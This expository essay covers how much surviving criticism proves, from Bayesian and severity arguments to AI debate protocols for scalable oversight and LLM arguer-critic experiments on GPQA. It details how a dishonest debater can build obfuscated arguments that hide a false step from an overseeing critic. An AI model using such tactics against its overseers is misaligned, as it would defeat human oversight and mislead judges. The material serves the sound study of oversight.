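Suppose three critics, each with a detection rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, examine the same argument and none defeats it. If their errors are independent, each survival multiplies the odds that the argument is unflawed by 2.25, so a prior of 50% becomes 92%. Six such critics would take it above 99%, and nine above 99.9%. *Odds Law* proves that, in general, the number of independent checks needed grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy required. But adding critics also makes good arguments fail more often. An unflawed argument's chance of surviving falls from 73% with three of these critics to 39% with nine.

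Independence here means that if an argument is flawed, one critic's failure to notice doesn't make the next critic's failure more likely. This is a strong assumption, because some flaws are harder to find than others. Suppose each critic catches 90% of easy flaws and 30% of hard ones, and half of flawed arguments have an easy flaw while the other half have a hard one. Each critic still detects 60% of flawed arguments overall. But all three critics miss 17% of them, up from 6% under independence, and the probability that an argument is sound after surviving all three is 81%.

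In the extreme case, all three critics catch the same 60% of flawed arguments, so the second and third catch none that the first missed. If their false alarms are still independent, the probability falls from 69% after the first critic to 65% after the third.

*Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes this danger in economic theory, where AI agents propose results and another AI system tries to break them. If both accept the same flawed lemma, the error goes unnoticed. A numerical check can also confirm a false claim if it uses only one set of random numbers, as the checks in one of the project's runs did.

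Consulting the same AI critic repeatedly can make a flawed argument more likely to survive, depending on how one combines the verdicts. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) models each candidate answer as having its own fixed probability of passing each reading. Suppose a flawed argument has a 60% chance of passing each time. If it must pass all three readings, it survives 22% of the time. If a majority decides, it survives 65% of the time with three readings and 98% with 101, because more readings make the majority more likely to match the critic's usual verdict, which here is wrong. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) also argues that repeated agreement doesn't justify trusting an AI judge without separate evidence that it can tell true claims from false ones.

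### More than one draft

An arguer can also try repeatedly. If the critic catches 90% of flawed drafts and the arguer submits 20 independent ones, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or 88%. To keep that chance to 5%, the critic would have to catch 99.7% of flawed drafts.

Someone who sees only the surviving draft can easily be misled. Suppose an arguer is equally likely to have a good case, whose drafts are all unflawed, or a bad one, whose drafts are all flawed. The critic catches 90% of flawed drafts and wrongly flags 10% of unflawed ones. If the arguer had one attempt and the draft survived, there is a 90% chance that the case is good. If the arguer had 20 attempts and showed only a draft that survived, the chance is 53%, because almost every arguer would have had a surviving draft to show.

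The drafts may not be independent. If they all repeat one flaw that the critic reliably recognises, extra attempts help the arguer little. But an arguer who learns from each rejection what the critic misses may succeed more often than with independent drafts.

The number of attempts matters in a different way when an arguer produces a mixture of good and bad drafts. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) considers language models that generate many solutions to a mathematics problem and keep those that pass a verifier. If a model solves a problem correctly with probability α, and the verifier passes every correct solution and a fraction ε of wrong ones, then the probability that a passing solution is wrong is:

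(1 − α)ε / [α + (1 − α)ε]

The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula. With ε at 10%, about 9% of passing solutions are wrong for a problem the model solves half the time, and 91% are wrong for a harder one it solves one time in a hundred. But more attempts make the harder problem more likely to yield a passing solution. The chance is 11% with one attempt and 90% with 20. The share of wrong answers in a collection of passing solutions can therefore rise as the model makes more attempts, because the collection gains wrong answers to hard problems that would otherwise have had no passing solution.

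### Severe tests

Deborah Mayo's account of testing uses the detection rate but no prior. According to *Severe Testing* (Mayo 2025), data are evidence for a claim only if the claim agrees with the data and would very probably have agreed less well if it were false. The severity of a test is the probability of that poorer agreement. On this view, a critic's failure to find a flaw is good evidence that there is none only if the critic would very probably have found one had it been there.

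Severity depends on which flaw is in question. In an example of Mayo's, scientists measure the temperature of a body of water 100 times to see whether its true mean exceeds 150 degrees Fahrenheit. The average of their readings has a standard error of one degree, and they report an excess only if the average reaches 152. Suppose the average is 151, so they report nothing. If the true mean were 153, the average would have had a 98% chance of being above 151, so the result is good evidence that the mean is below 153. If the true mean were 150.5, that chance would have been only 31%, so the result is poor evidence that the mean is below 150.5. Likewise, a failed search can rule out large errors in an argument without ruling out small ones, and a small error may be enough to invalidate a proof.

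Mayo intends severity to measure how well a test has probed a claim, not how probable the claim is. If only 1% of a group of arguments are unflawed, and a critic detects 95% of the flawed ones but wrongly objects to 10% of the unflawed ones, then only 15% of the survivors are unflawed, although each has passed a fairly severe test. Mayo could reply that this percentage describes the survivors as a group and doesn't measure how well a particular argument has been tested. But someone who has to decide whether to rely on that argument, and who knows it came from this group, would be unwise to ignore the 15%.

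Mayo argues that a test is weaker when its result was selected by searching the data. Suppose a researcher finds no benefit in a drug trial, then searches through patients' ages, jobs and medical histories until some group appears to have done better on the drug. The search would probably have found such a group even if the drug did nothing, so in Mayo's view the selection affects "the capability of the test to have unearthed errors". She objects to accounting for the selection by giving the result a low prior probability instead.

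Many Bayesians think severity shouldn't matter once the data are known, because the evidence depends only on how probable the actual data are under each hypothesis, not on results that might have occurred but didn't. This dispute matters less when we know only that an argument survived. The miss rate is the probability that a flawed argument survives, so a Bayesian has to use it too. The number of drafts matters for the same reason if the arguer reports only that one of them survived.

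Assessing severity requires knowing how likely the search was to expose each relevant way the claim could be false, and how someone chose the claim and the test. This is very difficult for a broad scientific theory. General relativity predicts almost the same results as Newton's theory for most of the tests that Newton's theory passed before 1900, so those tests were unlikely to show that Newton's theory was false. Mayo accepts that tests can severely probe only limited parts of a theory at a time. For example, astronomers studying the eclipse observations that supported Einstein first asked whether starlight bent more than Newton's theory allowed, and then separately whether the sun's gravity was the cause.

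### When nobody knows how hard the search is

Often nobody knows how likely a search was to succeed. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) prove in *The No Alternatives Argument* that even then, a failed search for alternatives to a theory can give some support to the claim that the theory is empirically adequate, meaning consistent with all past and future observations. That claim is weaker than the claim that the theory is true.

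"The No Alternatives Argument" proves that, under certain assumptions, failing to find an alternative to a theory always raises the probability that the theory is adequate. It assumes that the number of possible alternatives is unknown and is independent of how hard the problem is for the scientists. It also assumes that the outcome of the search bears on the theory only through this number. A larger number must never make it more likely that scientists have already found an adequate theory, or that a search finds no alternative, and for at least one pair of possible numbers, the larger must make both less likely. The proof compares the possible numbers in pairs and shows that a failed search shifts belief towards the smaller ones, which favour the theory.

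The theorem doesn't determine how much a failed search should raise confidence in a theory. Suppose the theory has either no alternatives or five, with equal probability, and is adequate with probability 80% in the first case and 20% in the second. In either case, the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. If there are five alternatives, scientists fail to find any of them 10% of the time when the problem is easy and 90% of the time when it is hard. A failed search then raises the probability that the theory is adequate from 50% to 60%, but it also raises the probability that the problem is hard from 50% to 63%.

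Dawid and colleagues recognise that scientists' failure to find an alternative to a theory may be better evidence that the problem is too hard for current science than that the theory is right. A critic's failure to find a rebuttal is ambiguous in the same way, since rebuttals may be rare or the critic may be unable to find them.

The best evidence of a search's difficulty is a record of similar searches. Dawid and colleagues suggest that if theories in a research programme have repeatedly made correct predictions, there were probably few alternatives to them, and scientists can use that experience to set their expectations for the next theory. From the 1980s, for example, physicists trusted the Higgs mechanism, which explains how some particles get their mass, largely because they knew of no other way to account for the data. In 2012 they found a particle of the kind it predicts, which supported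 that trust. Philosophical theories have no comparable record of tests, so Dawid and colleagues doubt that anyone could quantify the support such theories get from a lack of alternatives.

Other philosophers have questioned how much the theorem achieves. Tushar Menon argued that the support is significant only for implausible priors about the number of alternatives. *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* replies that the necessary priors are plausible in a successful research field. *Dawid et al.’s [2015] no alternatives argument* objects that the proof begs the question against empiricists, because it can persuade only people who already accept that a theory can gain support without observations of what it describes. The theorem does seem to show that a failed search usually raises confidence, but without some knowledge of how likely the searchers were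 to succeed, the increase could be tiny.

### A bound that needs no prior

People who disagree about an argument may also disagree about its prior, and Bayes' rule can't settle that. Another option is to limit the probability of false acceptance, whatever the prior is. Zhang and colleagues do this with a running evidence value that starts at 1.

Before each check, the organiser reviewing the conference schedule sets a false-pass bound, an upper limit on the probability that the check would pass a false claim, allowing for human error. If the claim passes, the organiser divides the evidence value by that bound. If it fails, the organiser rejects the claim and stops. The organiser accepts the claim once the evidence value reaches 1/δ, where δ is the highest acceptable probability of accepting a false claim.

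Suppose the schedule has 20 requirements and δ is 0.05, so the evidence value must reach 20. If the organiser picks a requirement at random each time and never makes a mistake, the false-pass bound is 0.95, and each pass multiplies the value by about 1.053. The value is 19.6 after 58 passes and 20.6 after 59, so acceptance takes 59 passes. If the organiser carries out each check correctly at least 90% of the time, the bound rises to 1 − 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.955, and acceptance takes 66 passes.

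If the claim is false, the evidence value has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. If the value is currently M and the next check has false-pass bound q, the value becomes M/q with probability at most q and otherwise becomes zero, so its expected value after the check is at most q × M/q = M. Since it starts at 1 and can't be expected to rise, its expected value at any later point is at most 1. If it had more than a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, an organiser who stopped as soon as it did would have an expected value above 20 × 0.05 = 1, which is impossible. Similarly, a gambler who starts with one dollar and plays only fair or unfavourable games has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 dollars.

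The argument holds even if the checks are dependent and however the language model adapts its answers, provided each bound is correct given everything that has happened so far. The organiser can look at the value after every check and stop at any time.

An evidence value of 20 does not mean that the claim is 95% likely to be true. Zhang and colleagues state that the value is not a posterior probability, which is the probability that a claim is true given the evidence. Suppose only 100 of 10,000 schedules have no conflicts, each of the others has exactly one, and the organiser makes no mistakes. All 100 good schedules pass 59 checks, but about 480 of the bad ones do too, so only 17% of the accepted schedules are good. The guarantee still holds, because the organiser accepted fewer than 5% of the bad schedules.

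### What the bound costs and what it covers

Random checking is an inefficient way to review this schedule. An organiser who never errs could check each of the 20 requirements once and know whether the schedule meets them all. Even 59 random draws give a weaker result, because they repeat some requirements and may miss others. Zhang and colleagues calculate that with 100 requirements and 90% reliable checking, acceptance would take 332 passes.

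The method works much better when a single check can expose an error anywhere in the claim. Zhang and colleagues use the example of a language model that claims C is the product of two large tables of numbers, A and B. Instead of multiplying the tables out in full, the reviewer can multiply both AB and C by a random column of zeros and ones and compare the results, which takes far less work if done in the right order. If C is wrong anywhere, this test exposes it at least half the time. Each test that C passes therefore doubles the evidence value, and five passes raise it to 32.

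Human error can make long reviews impractical even when the bound on false acceptance holds. If the organiser is only guaranteed to carry out each check correctly 90% of the time, and any mistake might cause a failure, a good schedule's guaranteed chance of passing 66 checks is about one in a thousand. The actual chance may be much higher, since a good schedule can still pass a check done incorrectly. But to guarantee a good schedule an 80% chance of passing 59 checks, the organiser would have to do each one correctly about 99.6% of the time.

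The bound applies to one review of one fixed claim. If the language model revises a rejected schedule and resubmits it, a new review begins, and Zhang and colleagues' theorems don't limit the chance of an error across the series. With 20 bad schedules, each with a 5% chance of acceptance, the chance of accepting at least one is 64% if the reviews are independent. An organiser who plans for up to 20 reviews could divide the 5% equally among them, but each review would then have to reach an evidence value of 400, which takes 117 passes if the checking is error-free.

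Only random draws from the complete list count as evidence, but Zhang and colleagues let the organiser also ask about suspicious entries, which may find conflicts faster. If each round has a 50% chance of being a random check and the model can't tell which kind of question it is answering, the false-pass bound for every round is 0.975, and acceptance takes 119 passes. The organiser's own questions can still lead to a rejection, but they don't strengthen the guarantee. If the organiser asks only those questions, the evidence value stays at 1 however many the claim survives, unless someone can justify a false-pass bound for them.

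## What complexity theory proves about critics with limited computation

Showing that an argument has no rebuttal is hard without a complete list of possible rebuttals. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, helps explain why. It also identifies some arguments for which a limited critic can still give a guarantee.

A single good rebuttal is often quick to check. To refute the claim that a logical formula is always true, a critic only has to give one combination of true and false that makes it false. Establishing the claim means ruling out every combination, and a formula with 300 simple statements has about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> of them. Some claims that rule out many possibilities still have short proofs. For example, a number greater than 1 is prime if no smaller number except 1 divides it, and Vaughan Pratt showed in 1975 that every prime has a short proof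 that it is prime. But nobody knows whether every formula that is always true has a short proof. If they all did, NP would equal coNP. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and coNP is the class in which every "no" has one. Most complexity theorists think the classes differ, but nobody has proved it.

The claim that an argument withstands criticism is more complicated if the arguer can answer rebuttals. It then means that the arguer has a reply to every objection, a further reply to every objection to that reply, and so on. Questions of this form belong to a class called PSPACE, which contains every question a computer can settle with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that two debaters who play optimally can lead a fast judge to the right answer to any question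 in PSPACE. However, they assumed that the debaters have unlimited computation.

### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, tested debate with human debaters and judges on physics problems. They chose judges who answered five critical-reasoning questions correctly but got at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the debate problems would be hard for the judges.

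Barnes and Christiano changed the rules to stop several tricks that dishonest debaters used. For example, a debater could make a vague statement early and later give it whatever meaning was convenient. Under the new rules, the opponent could question the debater's teammate, who had read only as far as the vague statement. If the teammate gave a different meaning, the judge would see the inconsistency.

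The researchers found no rule that stopped obfuscated arguments. They could construct one for every physics question they were studying, including problems about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. In one of these arguments, answering "yes" to two sub-questions is supposed to establish that the answer to the main question is "It speeds up". Each "yes" rests on further sub-questions. There is a mistake somewhere in the tree, but the early branches don't show which half contains it, and the only obvious way to find it is to check every step.

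Honest arguments about these problems were also long. Barnes and Christiano partly wrote out two of them, and each already had around 30 steps when less than half of its tree was complete. When the debaters disagreed about a final step, one might call it almost certain and the other 96% likely. A judge often had to be at least 99% confident to decide for the honest side, and Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably unreasonable to expect.

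A debater can construct an obfuscated argument without knowing where its flaw is. Suppose the debater is defending a false statement S. The debater picks a statement B that is about as likely to be true as false, and replaces S with two claims, "if B is true, then S is true" and "if that first claim is true, then S is true". Together they imply S. Because S is false, exactly one of them is false, the first if B is true and the second if B is false. A critic who doesn't know whether B is true can't tell which. The debater can then split both claims the same way, using new statements in place of B. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and exactly one is false.

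Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a published 617-digit product of two large primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest arguer who says it has no prime factors can pick a number X and claim that there are none below X and none above it. The critic knows that at least one of these claims is false, but if the critic could reliably tell which one, it could also factor the number.

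*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) describes a version in which the arguer divides the candidates into many intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. The intervals only need to cover the numbers up to the square root of RSA-2048, so exactly one contains a factor. When the critic picks an interval to dispute, the arguer divides it again. If there are ten intervals each time, a critic who guesses has a one in a million chance of picking the interval with the factor in all of the first six rounds, and the intervals are still far too large to search.

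A critic can correctly object that some step in an obfuscated argument must be wrong without being able to say which. But an opponent of a sound argument with 1,024 steps can make the same objection. No long argument survives if the judge always accepts it, and every obfuscated argument survives if the judge never does. Checking a few steps hardly helps, because all of the sound argument's steps are correct, and so are almost all of the obfuscated one's.

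The judge needs to know whether the critic would probably have found a flaw if there were one. For RSA-2048, the honest side might be able to show this, because the proof that the primality test works is much easier to check than a claim about factors. Barnes and Christiano therefore doubt that this example would cause trouble in practice. But in physics, an expert may distrust an argument only because it approaches the problem in a way that usually gets messy, a pattern that is hard to prove to a layperson.

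They concluded that debate can be trusted only when a random search would probably find a flaw, either because the argument is small or because it stays correct unless it has many flaws. They had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws in their physics arguments, so their experiments don't show how often a determined critic would fail. But the logical construction shows that knowing a conclusion is false can do little to help a critic find the false step.

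### Writing out every step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by requiring the arguer to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. The critic reads all of it and names one step, and the judge checks only that step.

If the argument has T steps, the honest side needs computation roughly proportional to T log T, and the number of human judgments doesn't grow with T. This works even if the dishonest side has unlimited computation, because the critic can evaluate every step by predicting what a person would say about it. An arguer therefore can't hide a false claim behind a step that the critic can't assess.

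The paper also covers judgments on which people disagree. Suppose the arguer is an AI system reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and it leaves out one study because of a flaw in that study's method. It has to state the probability that a person would agree about the flaw, say 75%. If the critic objects, the judge polls people, and the arguer wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

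The number of human judgments needed depends on how sensitive the conclusion is to small errors in these probabilities, not on the length of the argument. If shifting each probability by up to a small amount shifts the probability of the final answer by at most K times that amount, the number of judgments grows with K<sup>2</sup>. Even with K = 1, the published protocol requires about 20 million judgments to settle one objection, although the version of the proof the researchers checked in Lean uses different constants.

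The more serious limitation is that someone has to write out the whole argument. An AI system may reach an answer quickly using patterns learned from a huge amount of data, while the shortest justification a person could follow is too long to produce. Suppose the system's reasoning takes 1,000 steps, and explaining each step to a person takes another 1,000. A full transcript would have a million steps. The arguer could write only the original 1,000 and expand one that the critic chooses, but the critic may be unable to evaluate some of the unexpanded steps. The arguer can then hide a false step among them, as with the intervals.

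"Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments" suggests testing whether the arguer can answer the sort of question its argument relies on. In the factoring example, the critic could multiply two primes of its own choosing and ask a fresh copy of the arguer for the factors of the product. The critic knows the answer, so it can expose an arguer that pretends to know. This only works for problems that the critic can create together with their solutions and that look just like the ones in the debate. For some puzzles based on cryptographic hash functions, creating a puzzle with a known solution is as hard as solving one. A commenter pointed out that the arguer could also reply that it doesn't know, and one of the essay's authors agreed that they had no way to make the protocol work in general.

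### Estimating where the flaw might be

A critic may not need to find the flaw in an argument if it can estimate how likely each step is to be wrong. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol in which the arguer divides a claim into sub-claims and the critic assigns a probability to each. The arguer then chooses a sub-claim to examine further and says whether the critic's probability for it is too high or too low.

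Each round compares the critic's probability for the current claim with the probability implied by the critic's estimates for the sub-claims. The arguer gains if the two probabilities differ in the direction it predicted and loses if they differ in the other direction. The last round instead compares the critic's probability for the current claim with a human judgment.

Suppose the arguer claims that none of ten intervals contains a factor, when one does. The critic can reply that exactly one does, and give each interval a 10% chance of being the one. These estimates are consistent with the arguer's claim being false. To gain, the arguer must find an interval for which 10% is a bad estimate. It doesn't know where the factor is either, so on average it gains nothing.

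The general theorem is that for any strategy the arguer uses, there is a critic that needs only moderately more computation than the arguer and whose probabilities the arguer can hardly distinguish from the truth. The proof builds this critic by repeatedly finding an error the arguer could exploit and correcting it. Nobody could carry out this construction, because each correction requires the right answers. The theorem therefore shows only that such a critic exists, and experiments are needed to test whether training can find one.

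The bound on the critic's computation also includes a factor of 2<sup>3q</sup>, where q is the number of sub-claims in each round. This factor is about a billion for ten sub-claims and has 90 digits for 99. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so the critic may still lose on a particular one.

A critic could abuse its freedom to be uncertain by assigning slightly low probabilities to many true sub-claims, and if the conclusion needs all of them, these small doubts add up to a large one. The protocol therefore guarantees that an honest arguer succeeds only if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the sub-claims can't greatly change the probability of the conclusion. An honest arguer with only unstable arguments loses, because the protocol can't distinguish them from obfuscated ones.

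An early version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, and its main theorem contained an error. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the error, and they co-wrote the revised version, dated July 2026.

### Fractional block sensitivity

The same three researchers and Jonah Brown-Cohen later found a simpler protocol with a stronger guarantee. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) measure how easily errors in sub-claims could reverse a conclusion. The critic uses this measure to decide where to look.

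Before the debate, everyone agrees on a rule for combining sub-claims, a number of levels d, and a limit on how sensitive the argument may be. The arguer then states its answer to the main question, and each level proceeds as follows:

1. The arguer divides the current claim into sub-claims and says whether each is true or false. If the agreed rule doesn't then give the answer it has already stated, it loses.
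2. The critic calculates how sensitive the result is to errors in these answers. If it exceeds the limit, the arguer loses.
3. Otherwise, the critic picks one sub-claim at random, with probabilities that come from the same calculation, and this becomes the current claim for the next level.

After d levels, the judge checks the one remaining claim directly. The arguer wins if its answer to that claim is correct.

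The measure of sensitivity is called fractional block sensitivity, written ρ. Call a set of sub-claims sensitive if reversing the arguer's answers to all of them would reverse the result. Give each sub-claim i a weight t<sub>i</sub> of zero or more, so that the weights in every sensitive set add up to at least 1. The smallest possible total of all the weights is ρ:

ρ = min { Σ<sub>i</sub> t<sub>i</sub> | t<sub>i</sub> ≥ 0, and Σ<sub>i∈B</sub> t<sub>i</sub> ≥ 1 for every sensitive set B }

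The critic picks each sub-claim with probability t<sub>i</sub> divided by the total weight. Suppose the arguer's claim is false. Reversing the arguer's wrong answers to sub-claims would make every answer correct, and the rule would then give the correct result, which is the opposite of the arguer's. The set of wrongly answered sub-claims is therefore sensitive, so its weights add up to at least 1, and the critic has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a sub-claim from it.

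The arguer now has to defend another false claim, and the same reasoning applies at the next level. If ρ is the limit at every level, there is a chance of at least ρ<sup>−d</sup> that after d levels the arguer has already lost or is still defending a false claim. The judge then rejects any false claim that remains. The critic does not need to know which sub-claims are false.

Suppose the agreed rule is that a claim is true if most of 600 papers are correct and support it, and the arguer says that 400 do. If the claim is false, at least 100 of those 400 must be wrong. Giving each of the 400 a weight of 1/100 satisfies the condition, and the total weight of 4 is the smallest possible, so ρ = 4. A critic who picks one of the 400 at random has at least a 25% chance of picking a wrong one.

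If the arguer says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, a single error would reverse the majority. Each of the 50 needs a weight of 1, so ρ = 50. If the conclusion requires all 99 steps of an argument to hold, any of the 99 could be the only false one, so ρ = 99. If any one of five conditions is enough to make a claim true, and the arguer says that all five hold, the claim can be false only if all five are false. In that case the critic will find an error wherever it looks, so ρ = 1.

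The critic can repeat the whole process to improve its chances. If ρ is the same at every level, the number of runs that guarantees a 95% chance of catching a false claim is:

| Argument | ρ | Runs at depth 1 | Chance per run at depth 3 | Runs at depth 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 400 of 600 papers, majority rule | 4 | 11 | 1 in 64 | 191 |
| 50 of 99 papers, majority rule | 50 | 149 | 1 in 125,000 | about 374,000 |
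| All 99 steps must hold | 99 | 296 | 1 in 970,299 | about 2.9 million |

The first argument is by far the largest of the three, with 600 sub-claims for every claim and 216 million claims at the bottom, but checking 191 of those is enough. The argument in which every step must hold has only 970,299 claims at the bottom. Checking each of them once would take about a third as many checks as the random runs and would leave no doubt.

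This protocol rejects the obfuscated argument about factors. "No factor in any of these ten intervals" has ρ = 10, so the arguer loses immediately if the limit is 4. The arguer could reduce ρ to 2 by dividing the numbers into two intervals each time, but would then need about 1,000 levels to reach single numbers that a judge can check. The rules set the number of levels in advance, and with 1,000 of them the guaranteed chance of catching the error would be only 2<sup>−1000</sup>.

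Unlike prover-estimator debate, the protocol gives a guarantee for each individual question. An honest arguer that can answer every sub-claim and keep ρ within the limit always wins, and an honest critic doesn't have to adapt its strategy to the arguer's.

### A limit on what any critic can do

Li and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a cleverer critic can't do much better than random sampling unless it knows something about the sub-claims beyond what checking them one at a time reveals. This holds even if the critic can see the entire tree of claims, question the arguer at length, and choose each check in light of the earlier ones. The checks counted are all those in which the critic or the judge finds out whether a claim at the bottom of the tree is true.

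Suppose the argument's conclusion is true, and ρ is at least some given value for every claim above the bottom level. Then for any critic that makes m checks, there are true bottom-level claims that, if false, would make the conclusion false but change the critic's probability of accepting it by at most mρ<sup>−d</sup>.

A chain of 99 steps shows why. If a critic makes ten checks, at least one step has no more than a 10/99 chance of being checked. If only that step is false, the critic sees what it would see in a sound argument until it checks that step, so its chance of checking it is still at most 10/99. For other rules, the proof uses a sensitive set that the critic is unlikely to check, and the arguer is wrong about everything in it. At greater depths, the proof repeats this construction at each level.

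A critic's detection rate minus its false-alarm rate is how much more likely it is to accept a true claim than a false one. This difference is 0.95 for a critic that accepts every true claim and rejects 95% of false ones. At depth 3, achieving it takes at least 61 checks if ρ = 4, and at least about 922,000 if ρ = 99. The protocol uses roughly three times as many in each case, so the number of checks could be reduced by at most a factor of about three.

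The same amount of searching can therefore provide much stronger evidence for an argument that tolerates errors than for a long chain of steps. Suppose a claim has a 50% prior probability and a critic makes ten random checks at depth 1, without mistakes. If the claim rests on 400 of 600 papers, a false claim survives at most about 6% of the time, so survival raises its probability to at least 95%. If the claim needs all 99 steps of a chain to hold, and exactly one step would be false if the claim were false, survival raises its probability to only 53%.

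Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, find a similar division without using a critic. They question debate's assumptions that the two AI systems have equal abilities and that one of them is truthful. In their protocols, a single arguer tries to convince a judge, who checks some of the human judgments the result depends on. This can work if changing a small fraction of the judgments wouldn't change the result. They cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no such method works for every computation, because when the result depends on every judgment being right, the judge has to check them all.

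### When the critic can do better

The lower bound assumes that human judgment is a black box, meaning that the only way to learn what a person would say about a claim is to ask them. Without this assumption, a critic can sometimes check a long chain quickly. In Zhang and colleagues' example of multiplying two tables of numbers, ρ is a million if the product has a million entries and the critic checks each one separately. Their random test avoids this by using the rules of arithmetic to check all the entries at once.

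Some of the best-known theorems in complexity theory depend on this kind of structure. IP = PSPACE shows that an untrusted arguer with unlimited computation can convince a fast judge of the answer to any question in PSPACE, without any critic. The PCP theorem shows that an arguer can rewrite a proof so that a judge who reads three randomly chosen bits has a reasonable chance of noticing an error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that both results fail when the computation includes calls to a black box. Li and colleagues think it implausible that these methods could work for human judgment, since someone would have to "read the code" behind it.

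Long chains are a problem when they have more steps than anyone can check, or when nobody can check some of the steps reliably. A mathematical proof in Lean may have millions of steps, but a computer can check them all. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give machine-checkable proofs of mathematical sub-claims and use prover-estimator debate for less precise ones. In the example above, an AI critic that could predict human judgments reliably and with little computation could read all 970,299 bottom-level claims, and the judge would then have to check only the one the critic named.

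The lower bound also concerns the worst case. An arguer who wants to deceive will try to use only one false step, but a careless arguer may make several mistakes. If ten of the 99 steps are false, ten random checks have about a 67% chance of finding at least one, compared with 10% if only one is false. Real critics can also learn where mistakes usually occur and look there first. This may still work, but the bound shows that it provides no guarantee against an arguer who knows where the critic will look.

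### What the guarantees assume

All of these protocols treat the human judge's answers as correct by definition. If people would misjudge some bottom-level claim, an honest arguer who predicts their answers will defend the mistake, and an honest critic won't object. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, identifies systematic human error as a weak point for debate.

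Chen and colleagues argue that a result that depends on every human judgment being right isn't very meaningful, because human judgment is error-prone. If each of 99 judgments independently has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is 37%. They suggest making results more robust by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This helps with occasional slips, but not with a misconception that most people share.

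Li and colleagues also assume that everyone accepts the rule for combining sub-claims, and that a person can easily confirm that it applies. This is reasonable for a chain of deductions but more doubtful for the rule that a claim is true if most published papers support it, because researchers may publish positive results more often than negative ones. All 400 papers could then be sound and the claim still false. The critic would find nothing wrong with the papers, and the protocol doesn't let it attack the rule once the debate has started.

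Prover-estimator debate has a similar gap, because the critic only gives probabilities for the sub-claims that the arguer chooses. Irving and colleagues' original proposal let the critic raise considerations the arguer had left out, such as the missing passport in the holiday example. UK AISI's list of open problems includes bringing back these counterarguments without losing the protection against obfuscation.

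The protocols can also reject true claims. If exactly 50 of the 99 papers are correct and supportive, an honest arguer still loses whenever the limit on ρ is below 50. That loss is no evidence that the claim is false, because the protocol would have rejected the argument either way. Raising the limit allows more true claims to be accepted, but the number of runs needed grows with ρ<sup>d</sup>. The arguer needs only one sufficiently robust argument, so it may find a different one for the same conclusion, but such an argument may not exist.

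Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, show that true claims can also lose because a debate is short. In their model, two debaters take turns revealing facts to a judge who updates correctly on each one but can hear only a limited number. Suppose a claim is true only if 20 facts all hold, and the judge initially gives each fact an independent 50% chance. If the honest debater has time to reveal only ten of them, the judge will give the claim about a 0.1% chance of being true, so the other debater can win by revealing unrelated facts.

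Debate does better in this model when the evidence consists of independent considerations for and against, as in choosing a car. Each side presents its strongest points first, so if the points still unheard are weak, the judge's verdict will be close to the one a full hearing would produce. Short debates also work well when each further fact can change the answer by much less than the one before.

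Even a robust argument helps only if the arguer can answer all the questions in it. Barnes and Christiano doubt that the arguer will always be able to, because experts are often justifiably confident for reasons they couldn't explain step by step to a layperson. Someone who has solved hundreds of physics problems may recognise the right answer from experience without knowing an argument for it that a judge could check.

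## Experiments on whether answers that survive a challenge are correct

The guarantees in complexity theory depend on assumptions about how the arguer, critic and judge behave. Researchers can test how AI systems behave in these roles by using questions with known answers. One model answers a question and defends its answer, another tries to refute it, and the researchers count how many right and wrong answers survive.

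In several experiments by Zhang and colleagues, an arguer answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with a list of small claims. The critic, which is also the judge, can accept the answer, reject it, or challenge one of the claims. After a challenge, the arguer can add support or change its answer. If the critic reaches no verdict within 12 turns, the answer counts as rejected.

One question was about the best way to design a test kit during a retrovirus outbreak. The arguer chose an option that involved sequencing a DNA copy of the virus's RNA genome. The critic objected that modern machines can sequence RNA directly. The arguer replied that making the copy first is still the standard method for designing such kits, and the critic accepted the answer, which was correct.

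An answer survives if the critic accepts it and the arguer has never changed it. The critic can accept an answer immediately, so some answers survive without facing an objection.

### Survival rates for right and wrong answers

Three pairs of models worked through GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The first model in each pair is the arguer and the second is the critic.

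| Arguer and critic | First answers correct | Correct answers that survived | Wrong answers that survived | Survivors that were correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76% | 101 of 151 (67%) | 7 of 47 (15%) | 93.5% |
| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 77% | 83 of 153 (54%) | 2 of 45 (4%) | 97.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 96% | 109 of 190 (57%) | 3 of 8 (38%) | 97.3% |

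GPT-5.4-mini improved more than Flash-Lite on the answers it started with, although the two critics did equally well in the last column. 96% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's first answers were correct, so about 96% of the survivors would have been correct even if Flash-Lite had accepted answers at random. With GPT-5.4-mini, the share of correct answers rose from 77% at the start to 97.6% among the survivors.

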